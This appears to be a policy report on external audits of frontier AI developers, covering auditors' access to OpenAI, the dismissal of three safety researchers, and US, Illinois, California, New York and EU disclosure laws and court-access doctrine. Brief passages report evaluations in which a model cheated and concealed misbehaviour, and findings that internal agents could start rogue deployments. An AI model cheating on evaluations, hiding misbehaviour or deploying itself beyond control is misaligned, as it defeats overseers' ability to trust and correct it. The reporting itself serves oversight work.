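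The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an employee unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

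An engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Requiring confirmation makes sense because an employee may be repeating a rumour or misremembering, and because the company can be held to account for an attestation. But when an auditor asks for one, the company may be able to work out who has been talking, particularly if only a few approved people knew, so some employees may decide to keep quiet.

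Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared this to being an employee who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet. The company said it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that auditors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

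Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what auditors investigate, or set different terms for each auditor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Zvi was pleased that the assessments were happening at all, but pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

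The auditors' descriptions support part of this criticism. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. A narrow assessment can still be useful if it answers the question it was set up to answer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### The dismissed researchers

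OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

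Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a public letter to the company's safety leadership, all three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

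OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not give more specific reasons. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing that information. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

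The public statements do not settle who is right. OpenAI may have legal or security reasons for withholding details, but without those details the researchers can offer little more than a denial. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI chose in November. Korbak was not reassured, and called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

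Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals could make engineers less frank with auditors in future audits. Engineers now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and they may not know what those colleagues did wrong.

### Whether dependence on access softens reports

An auditor that hopes to be invited back may leave a criticism out of its report even if the company redacts nothing and makes no threats. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that auditors know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

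METR has acknowledged that the need for good working relationships was one reason it offered companies a silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report, and that this need also made it less willing to contest redactions. METR and Redwood have also acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report.

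A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," and claimed that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR said only that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. An auditor with no relationship to protect might well have done the same, but outsiders cannot check this because only METR and perhaps the companies know which claims were left out.

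METR and Redwood stand by their conclusions in both reports. They say these remained intact, though they were willing to give way on supporting details or wording. Some of what they published supports this. The Sol report, which OpenAI approved, says that METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. These examples show that unwelcome findings can be published, but not how many were left out.

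Developers also depend on auditors more than they used to. Since September they have had public promises to keep, and OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI had dropped METR soon after the Hugging Face report, many people would have suspected retaliation. The risk of such suspicion gives well-known auditors some protection, but a developer could end an obscure auditor's access without anyone noticing.

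The available evidence suggests that an auditor's dependence on access probably changes a report's emphasis, details and comparisons more than its main conclusions. Readers may lose little if they only want to know whether a model is dangerous, but much more if they are deciding whether to trust the company, because an incident that barely affects an estimate of risk can reveal a lot about how managers respond to a warning. In its reports on Codex-Max and Sol, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

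## What AI laws require to be published

A legislature can require a developer to publish an audit that its contract with the auditor would otherwise keep private. Illinois was the first American state to do this for frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The audits begin in 2028.

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor, to publish what the auditor wrote, or to publish its own account of its safety work. California and New York require only the last. Illinois requires all three, as would the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress. The White House Accord, which is not law, calls for an external audit but not for publication.

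| Law and status | Who must undergo an audit | Who receives the full report | What the developer must publish | What it may redact, and who decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315. Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | Audit report with redactions and a summary, within 30 days; its own safety framework and model reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything other laws protect. The developer decides | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
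| California SB 53. Signed September 2025 | Nobody | No audit report required | Its own framework and risk summaries, including the part outside evaluators played | The same grounds. The developer decides | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813. Bill introduced in 2025 | Nobody; certification would be voluntary | The bill requires no audit | No audit report | Not applicable | None for staying out |
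| California AB 1405. Bill introduced in 2025 | Nobody; the bill regulates auditors | The audited company | No audit report | Not applicable | None for developers that skip an audit |
| New York RAISE Act. Signed December 2025, later amended; in force from January 2027 | Nobody | No audit report required | Its own framework and risk summaries | Similar grounds. The developer decides | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
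| FRONTIER Act, section 4. House bill, July 2026 text | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion across three years | The developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Audit report with redactions and a summary, within 30 days; its own framework and model reports | The Illinois grounds plus "risk-prevention mechanisms". The developer decides | $1 million per violation per day |
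| FRONTIER Act, section 5. The same bill | The same, with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously; the Attorney General on request | Assessment report with redactions and a summary, within 30 days | Similar grounds plus personal privacy. The developer decides, but the Under Secretary can review | $1 million per violation per day |
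| EU AI Act, in force, and its voluntary Code of Practice, July 2025 | Code signatories with the riskiest models must use outside evaluators, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office receives the developer's model report and any outside reports that confidentiality allows | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. The developer decides | For breaching the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

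### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.

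The auditor mainly has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, model reports and the audit itself. Compliance includes following the developer's own published safety framework, but the developer sets the danger thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could report full compliance with weak rules. The audit report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess internal controls in detail, and disclose the methods, the staff involved and any conflicts of interest, but it does not have to include any tests of a model.

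The developer makes the redactions. The act lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but of these, only trade secrets appear in the list of permitted redactions. Information that is merely commercially sensitive should therefore stay in the published report.

The rules on redaction would be hard to enforce. State officials also receive the redacted report, and if they ask for access to the auditor's report, they get it "with redactions". Only the developer and the auditor are certain to have read the whole text. The state attorney general can sue over a published document that breaks the rules and might obtain the original by doing so, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that some regulators get the full report.

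Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Auditors have no right to tell readers whether the redacted material affects their conclusions, and developers may bind them to confidentiality. A redaction statement like the one in METR's four-company report would still depend on the auditor's contract with the developer.

The act penalizes developers that have no audit performed, which discourages them from quietly abandoning one. But it doesn't require developers to tell the public if they replace an auditor before the report is finished. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit duty covers.

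The act also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to outside auditors, so someone in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed could rely on this protection after going to the attorney general but not after going to METR.

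### California and New York rely on the company's account

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on the laws of California and New York. The act's main addition to those laws is the audit.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and whether outside evaluators were involved. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy the duty to publish summaries. Developers must disclose that an outside evaluator took part but not what the evaluator wrote, so a sentence like Anthropic's remark that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion" might meet the requirement.

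In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature describes the law's aim as more transparency and acknowledges that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. Penalties under SB 53 reach $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that went further, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the publication of redacted reports, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

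Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI but would not have required developers to publish an audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers could have volunteered for certification to gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and accept complaints about them. The list could help readers judge who wrote a report. Neither bill had created an audit requirement in California by July 2026, when Illinois became the first state to have one.

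New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act likewise relies on developers' own disclosures. The state amended it after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, bringing it closer to California's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts such laws, which have companies assess and disclose their own risks, with the "independent verification" that Illinois requires.

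These laws also require companies to report serious incidents to the state, but the definitions can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a report under SB 53, because the law's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Similarly, Illinois counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has no such condition, so a similar attack might count as a reportable loss of control.

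### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for an audit for large developers and a more demanding assessment for the very largest.

The large developers' audit resembles the one in Illinois. Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, and the company would publish the report with redactions. The government would see more than it does in Illinois, though the drafting is awkward. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted report, and another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, they seem to give the Under Secretary the full report and the Attorney General only the redacted one.

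For the very largest developers, a federally licensed independent verification organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which is harder than checking compliance. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. The organisation would also assess models that the company uses only internally, and would report at least every six months.

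It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy. A senior official of the organisation would have to certify that the report omitted no material information. The report would have to describe any material limits the developer had placed on the assessors' access. Auditors had to negotiate for terms like these under the contracts described earlier.

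The developer would still redact the public copy. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted report privately if necessary, and could also start a review without a request. Journalists, customers and the auditor could not request one. No other entry in the table includes a specific procedure for disputing a redaction.

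The bill lets a developer postpone its public model report until a wider launch if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons and sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that deployment. This could cover a limited release like that of Mythos 5.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline of a revision on 19 November that would preserve stronger state laws, but that the full revised text had not appeared by 29 November.

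Deciding which state laws are stronger may be difficult, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. The federal bill would let officials read unredacted reports, which Illinois does not guarantee. But Illinois would cover a developer with $600 million in annual revenue even if its AI spending were too low for the federal audit. Illinois could avoid some of the conflict because its act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent or stricter audit requirements.

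In December, Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, objected to the federal proposal's three-year limit on state laws, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies needed a consistent national approach. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

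### The European Union's conditional duty

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The article containing these duties does not require an outside audit. The European Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish their report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish audit reports.

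A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail to the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is at least as safe as one already shown to pose acceptable risk, or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the Commission's fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code.

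The company sends the AI Office a report on each model and attaches any available reports by outside evaluators. The Code provides for evaluators to control the publication of their findings, which gives them more formal independence than the American texts do. But the company only has to attach what existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a developer with a restrictive contract could limit what even the AI Office receives.

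The public gets less, because signatories publish only a summary of their framework and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken their safeguards. Article 78 of the Act also requires officials, and others who help apply it, to protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code, and expressly protects the effectiveness of inspections and audits. The article applies to those who receive a company's confidential information, so it does not prevent the company from publishing its own report.

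### Public-records requests

Incident reports that AI developers send to California's government are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so the public cannot obtain them with a records request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The attorney general or the state's emergency office can share the reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies.

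The Illinois General Assembly exempted more documents, partly because its law creates more. The exemption covers:

- incident reports;
- companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- unredacted audit reports held by the state;
- auditors' notes and working papers, if the state obtains them;
- reports by covered employees.

An Illinois resident will be able to read the redacted audit on the company's website but cannot use a records request to obtain the redacted passages. From 2029 the state will produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and combined figures may not show which company had a problem.

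The U.S. House bill exempts assessments of the largest developers from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers only material supplied under section 5. The compliance audits in section 4 have no such exemption, even though the Under Secretary would hold unredacted copies. Anyone requesting one would still have to overcome the Act's ordinary exemptions. If the sponsors did not intend this difference, they may remove it in the revised text.

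### The constitutional limit on compelled speech

When an American law requires a company to publish something, the company can object that the law compels speech. The First Amendment restricts such laws, but courts give the government considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose factual information about what they sell.

The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

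In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend the *Zauderer* rule to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notices described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. When a law compels opinions outside ordinary commercial speech, courts generally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech that does not qualify for the *Zauderer* rule.

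California lost two relevant cases in 2024 before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that the reporting provisions made companies express views on controversial subjects in terms the state had chosen, and would probably fail strict scrutiny. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

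The law challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. Businesses had to give these assessments to the state on request, and the law kept them confidential. The court still applied strict scrutiny and upheld an order blocking the requirement. A legislature therefore cannot assume that keeping a compelled AI audit report from the public will remove the constitutional problem.

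California's climate disclosure laws have had mixed results in court. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, with outside assurance of the figures, while SB 261 requires reports on their financial risks from climate change. A federal district judge refused to block either law in August 2025. In November the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during an appeal but left SB 253 in place. The court did not explain the difference in its short order, but the outcome is consistent with treating emissions figures as more factual than a company's account of its future risks.

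Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, whose courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but a 2006 decision could also cause legal problems there. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich*, the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois rule that required shops to put an "18" sticker on video games the state considered sexually explicit. The court found that the state's definition of "sexually explicit" was too opinion-based for the sticker to count as a factual disclosure.

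### The audits most exposed to a challenge

The FRONTIER Act's publication duty for the very largest developers looks the most vulnerable to a legal challenge of those in the table. They would have to post an auditor's judgment on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, along with a summary of the findings. Two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still weigh the benefits differently, so a developer could argue, much as X did, that the government was making it publish an opinion on a disputed question.

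The government would have good answers. The opinion would belong to a named auditor, and the developer could publish a reply beside it. The bill concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the laws in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* concerned how companies treat their users' lawful speech. Preventing mass casualties is clearly a compelling interest, so a court applying strict scrutiny would probably focus on whether Congress could have achieved the same purpose by compelling less speech.

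The Illinois report is easier to defend because it mainly assesses whether the company did what it had promised. That can still involve judgment, particularly about whether internal controls are adequate, but readers can compare a finding of non-compliance with a written commitment. California's law is also somewhat open to challenge because it requires developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. But it lets them choose most of the thresholds and wording, so the requirement is less comparable to the categories imposed on X.

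The safest requirement would probably be to publish only the auditor's name, the dates of the work, the systems examined and the access granted. Most of these facts are easy to check. Readers would learn how thorough the examination was but not what the auditor found.

Legislators could also have the auditor send its report to an agency and let the agency publish a redacted version. The published version would then be the government's own speech, although after *NetChoice* a developer could still challenge the duty to undergo the assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the very largest developers' assessments already go to the Under Secretary, but publication is left to the companies.

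## When courts open a private or closed proceeding to the public

Where no statute requires a company to publish a report, someone who wants to read it can still ask a court for access. American courts recognise two rights that might help. The First Amendment gives the public a qualified right to attend some government proceedings, and the common law, which judges have built up case by case, lets people inspect and copy public records, including court records. For both rights, judges look at what a proceeding or document does rather than what officials call it, so both might seem to cover a private report that serves a public function.

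### The test of experience and logic

The test for opening a proceeding to the public comes from a murder case. In 1981 California charged Robert Diaz, a nurse, with killing 12 patients using massive doses of a heart drug. A magistrate held a 41-day preliminary hearing to decide whether the evidence justified a trial, and closed it at Diaz's request, worried that the press might report only one side. The magistrate later refused to release the transcript to the Press-Enterprise Company, a newspaper publisher. California's Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem because, in its view, the public's right of access covered only actual trials.

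Seven of the nine justices disagreed when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court of California for the County of Riverside* (1986). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a court could not settle the question "solely on the label we give the event", particularly when a hearing worked much like a full trial. Under his opinion, a judge goes through three steps:

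1. The judge asks whether proceedings of this kind have traditionally been open. Burger went back to Aaron Burr's treason case in 1807, when the hearing moved to the hall of Virginia's House of Delegates because the courtroom was too small for the crowd. He found that state and federal courts had held preliminary hearings in public almost uniformly since then.
2. The judge asks whether public access plays "a significant positive role" in how the proceeding works. The standard example of one that fails is the grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides in secret whether to bring charges. If the news got out, suspects might flee and witnesses might be less frank.
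3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the public has a right of access, but the judge can still override it. To do so, the judge must make specific findings that closure is essential to protect a higher interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. If the interest is a fair trial, there must be a substantial probability that publicity would harm it, and no reasonable alternative that would protect it.

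Lawyers call the first two steps the experience and logic test. California's closure failed at the third step because the state's Supreme Court had asked only for a "reasonable likelihood" of harm and had not considered alternatives to complete closure, such as questioning potential jurors about what they had already heard.

At the first step, judges must look at experience with the type of hearing at issue throughout the United States, so a state cannot rely on its own practices. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *El Vocero v. Puerto Rico* (1993), where Puerto Rico had defended its closed hearings as a local tradition.

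Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in *Press-Enterprise*, had long believed that the Constitution protects some access to information about public affairs, but he objected to both halves of the test. He thought the historical evidence was weak because the public had no right to attend pretrial hearings when the states ratified the First Amendment. He also thought the benefits of openness were so general that they would justify opening grand juries, which the majority wanted to keep secret.

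Later courts have limited the test by requiring both experience and logic to favour access. In *Delaware Coalition for Open Government, Inc. v. Strine* (2013), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, summarised its earlier rulings. It had recognised a right to attend civil trials and city planning meetings, but not deportation hearings, and it had refused to extend the right to the records of state environmental agencies. Deportations and pollution matter a great deal to the public, so public importance alone does not establish a right of access.

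The opinion also lists the benefits that judges look for at the second step:

- People can discuss government affairs with a fuller understanding of them.
- The public can see that the process is fair.
- The community has an outlet for concern, hostility and emotion.
- Scrutiny acts as a check on corruption.
- Everyone involved does a better job.
- Fraud becomes less likely.

Many of these benefits go to people who never attend. As Burger explained, knowing that anyone may attend reassures them that the court is following its procedures.

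### Secret arbitration before Delaware judges

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a neutral person decide it, usually in private. In 2009, Delaware, the leading state for incorporating companies, began offering arbitration in its Court of Chancery, whose judges specialise in business law. They could arbitrate a dispute over at least $1 million if both sides consented, at least one was a Delaware business and neither was a consumer. The parties paid $12,000 to file and $6,000 for each day of arbitration after the first.

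A sitting judge heard the case in a courthouse during business hours, and the decision automatically became a court judgment. Delaware's Supreme Court could overturn it only in rare circumstances, such as fraud or misconduct by the arbitrator. But the case did not appear on the public docket, and only the parties and their representatives could attend. The Delaware Coalition for Open Government sued the judges who ran the programme.

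The Delaware judges wanted the appeals court to consider only the tradition of arbitration, while the Coalition wanted it to consider only the tradition of civil trials. Judge Dolores Sloviter, who wrote the main opinion, rejected both approaches. She reasoned that if courts accepted whatever name a state chose, the state could close its civil trials by calling them "sivel trials". But calling the arbitration a trial at the outset would assume what the Coalition had to show.

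Sloviter examined the histories of court proceedings and arbitration. English law had required judges to hear cases openly since 1267. Some early arbitrations were public, but most modern ones were private. Sloviter thought this privacy was natural when private arbitrators worked in private venues. Delaware's arbitrations used active judges and a courthouse and produced a binding court order, so she concluded that the tradition of open courts applied to them.

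She also expected opening the arbitrations to bring all six benefits. Shareholders would learn how Delaware resolved major business disputes, other lawyers and the press could scrutinise the judge, and witnesses would be less likely to lie.

Sloviter found Delaware's arguments for secrecy weak by comparison. The state wanted to protect trade secrets, but the court's ordinary rules already let parties file sensitive documents confidentially. It also said companies might lose prestige, which Sloviter accepted would be unpleasant for them but not harmful to the public. The state argued that privacy might make the parties less hostile, though she thought informality did more. It also predicted that openness would end the programme. Sloviter replied that parties would still get a faster and more flexible process, and that the programme was just a secret civil trial if secrecy was its only attraction.

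Judge Jane Roth dissented, viewing the programme as ordinary commercial arbitration with unusually well-qualified arbitrators. She reasoned that a judge who arbitrates has only the authority the parties agreed to give, not the coercive power of the state that backs a judge in a trial. Arbitration had been overwhelmingly private for centuries, Roth wrote, and the major arbitration bodies still closed their hearings unless the parties chose otherwise. Businesses had good reason to want privacy, since competitors could exploit trade secrets and financial details disclosed in public. In her view, Delaware had not meant to replace civil trials, and companies would go elsewhere if the state could not offer them confidentiality.

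Sloviter argued that the proceedings drew much of their legitimacy and authority from the state and would be far less attractive without it. That is persuasive, because the companies were paying for a state judge and a state judgment, and they wanted the public kept away from both. Roth was right that nobody had to take part, but consent does not explain why companies would pay a court $12,000 when private arbitrators were available.

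The ruling is narrower than Sloviter's reasoning suggests. Judge Julio Fuentes, who supplied the second vote, stressed that only the secrecy provisions were unconstitutional and that judges could go on arbitrating in public. He thought Delaware could probably find other ways to run such a programme, and he did not rule out a confidential one. Making the judgment less automatic would not have been enough for him, so he seems to have objected to the whole arrangement's official character. Hodgson Russ' *A Significant Development in Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2014) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2014. That left the decision in place, but it does not bind federal courts outside the Third Circuit.

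### When a report becomes a court record

When someone seeks access to a document, judges ask what part it plays in a court's decision. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires the document to be "relevant to the performance of the judicial function and useful in the judicial process". The D.C. Circuit, which covers Washington, looks at the document's role in deciding the case. A plea agreement that the parties withdrew before the judge ruled on it does not qualify there, because the judge made no decision for it to record. The public has a presumptive right to see a document that qualifies, but a strong enough interest in secrecy can outweigh that right.

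The cases closest to a private audit involve outside reviewers whom companies had to hire under settlements with the government. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the insurer American International Group (AIG) with securities violations. AIG settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and can enforce. The decree required AIG to hire an independent consultant to examine its policies and some past transactions and report his findings.

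Sue Reisinger, a reporter for two legal magazines, asked the court for the reports in 2011. She wanted to evaluate the work of the SEC and of the consultant, James Cole, who later became US deputy attorney general. A district judge ordered the release of redacted copies, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. American International Group* (2013).

Cole had not yet written the reports when the court approved the settlement, so they could not have influenced its decision. The court did not select or supervise him, and the decree did not require him to file anything with the court. AIG had presumably complied just by hiring him on the agreed terms, whether or not he produced a report. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the reports might help people oversee the SEC, but held that this did not make them judicial records. They were not other public records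 either, because a private consultant had written them, and giving copies to the government did not change that.

A banking regulator and a congressional committee had already seen the reports by AIG's consultant, with the district court's permission, when Reisinger requested them. AIG conceded that the reports might become judicial records if the court had to enforce the decree and their contents were relevant. Reisinger tried again, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. American International Group, Inc.* (2013) that she could not bring the same claim twice.

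The HSBC case was harder because the judge had ordered the report and received it. In December 2012 the bank admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder about $881 million through its American subsidiary. It also admitted handling transactions for customers under US sanctions. It forfeited $1.256 billion and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges after five years if the bank kept its promises. A government-approved monitor would report on the bank's progress to prosecutors and the bank itself, but not to the public.

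Judge John Gleeson approved the agreement on condition that he could supervise how the parties carried it out. He wrote that they had chosen to bring the matter into his court, and that the court was not "a potted plant". In April 2015 the government told him that the monitor considered HSBC's progress too slow in some respects, and Gleeson ordered the government to file the monitor's report. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had filed a complaint against HSBC with a consumer regulator, wrote to the court suggesting that the report might be relevant to his complaint. Gleeson decided to release the report with redactions and five of its six appendices sealed. The government objected that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals how to exploit the bank's weaknesses.

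The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson's decision in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). It held that the report was not a judicial document, so it did not have to weigh the government's fears. The Constitution leaves decisions about prosecution to the executive branch, and courts must presume that prosecutors act properly unless there is clear evidence that they have not. Gleeson's task was to check that the agreement was a genuine chance for HSBC to show good conduct and not a way around the deadline for a speedy trial. He had no authority to supervise the agreement, so he could not demand the report.

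Moore argued that a court would eventually need the report, either to dismiss the charges or to decide whether HSBC had broken its promises. The judges considered this speculative, because a breach might have nothing to do with the monitor's work, and a court might dismiss the charges without reading the report if nobody doubted the parties' good faith.

The Second Circuit had held in two earlier cases that similar reports were judicial documents. In *United States v. Amodeo* (1995), an officer investigated corruption in a union under a consent decree. She could ask the court for help, and her reports let the judge check that she was doing her job. In *United States v. Erie County* (2014), consultants monitored conditions at two jails under a settlement that required them to file their reports with the court. If the county did not comply with the settlement, the judge could reopen the case.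 The public was entitled to the reports even though the judge had not yet acted on them, because the public may also want to examine a judge's inaction.

The union officer, the jail consultants and HSBC's monitor did much the same work, but the union and jail settlements gave a court a role in enforcement, while HSBC's left enforcement to the Justice Department. The people who draft a settlement therefore have considerable power over whether the public ever reads the reviewer's findings, and those findings may embarrass them.

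### Why these tests need a public decision-maker

In *Strine*, the public gained access because a judge was deciding the dispute. If the companies had hired a private arbitrator, they could have kept everything secret, even with the same money at stake and the same consequences for shareholders. Delaware's law also allowed people other than Chancery judges to serve as arbitrators, but the Coalition did not challenge those proceedings and the court did not rule on them.

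The right to judicial documents is narrower still. In the HSBC case, the monitor wrote his report to help prosecutors decide whether to pursue serious criminal charges. The prosecutors were public officials, but the report stayed closed because they were not a court. When a company uses a report mainly for its own decisions, as AI developers do with audits, there may be no public decision-maker.

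A reasonable objection to this limit is that the settlement kept the evidence from the public. Anyone could have attended a trial of HSBC, but the settlement replaced it with a private, more thorough examination of much of the same conduct. More than 20 news organisations and press groups supported Moore on appeal.

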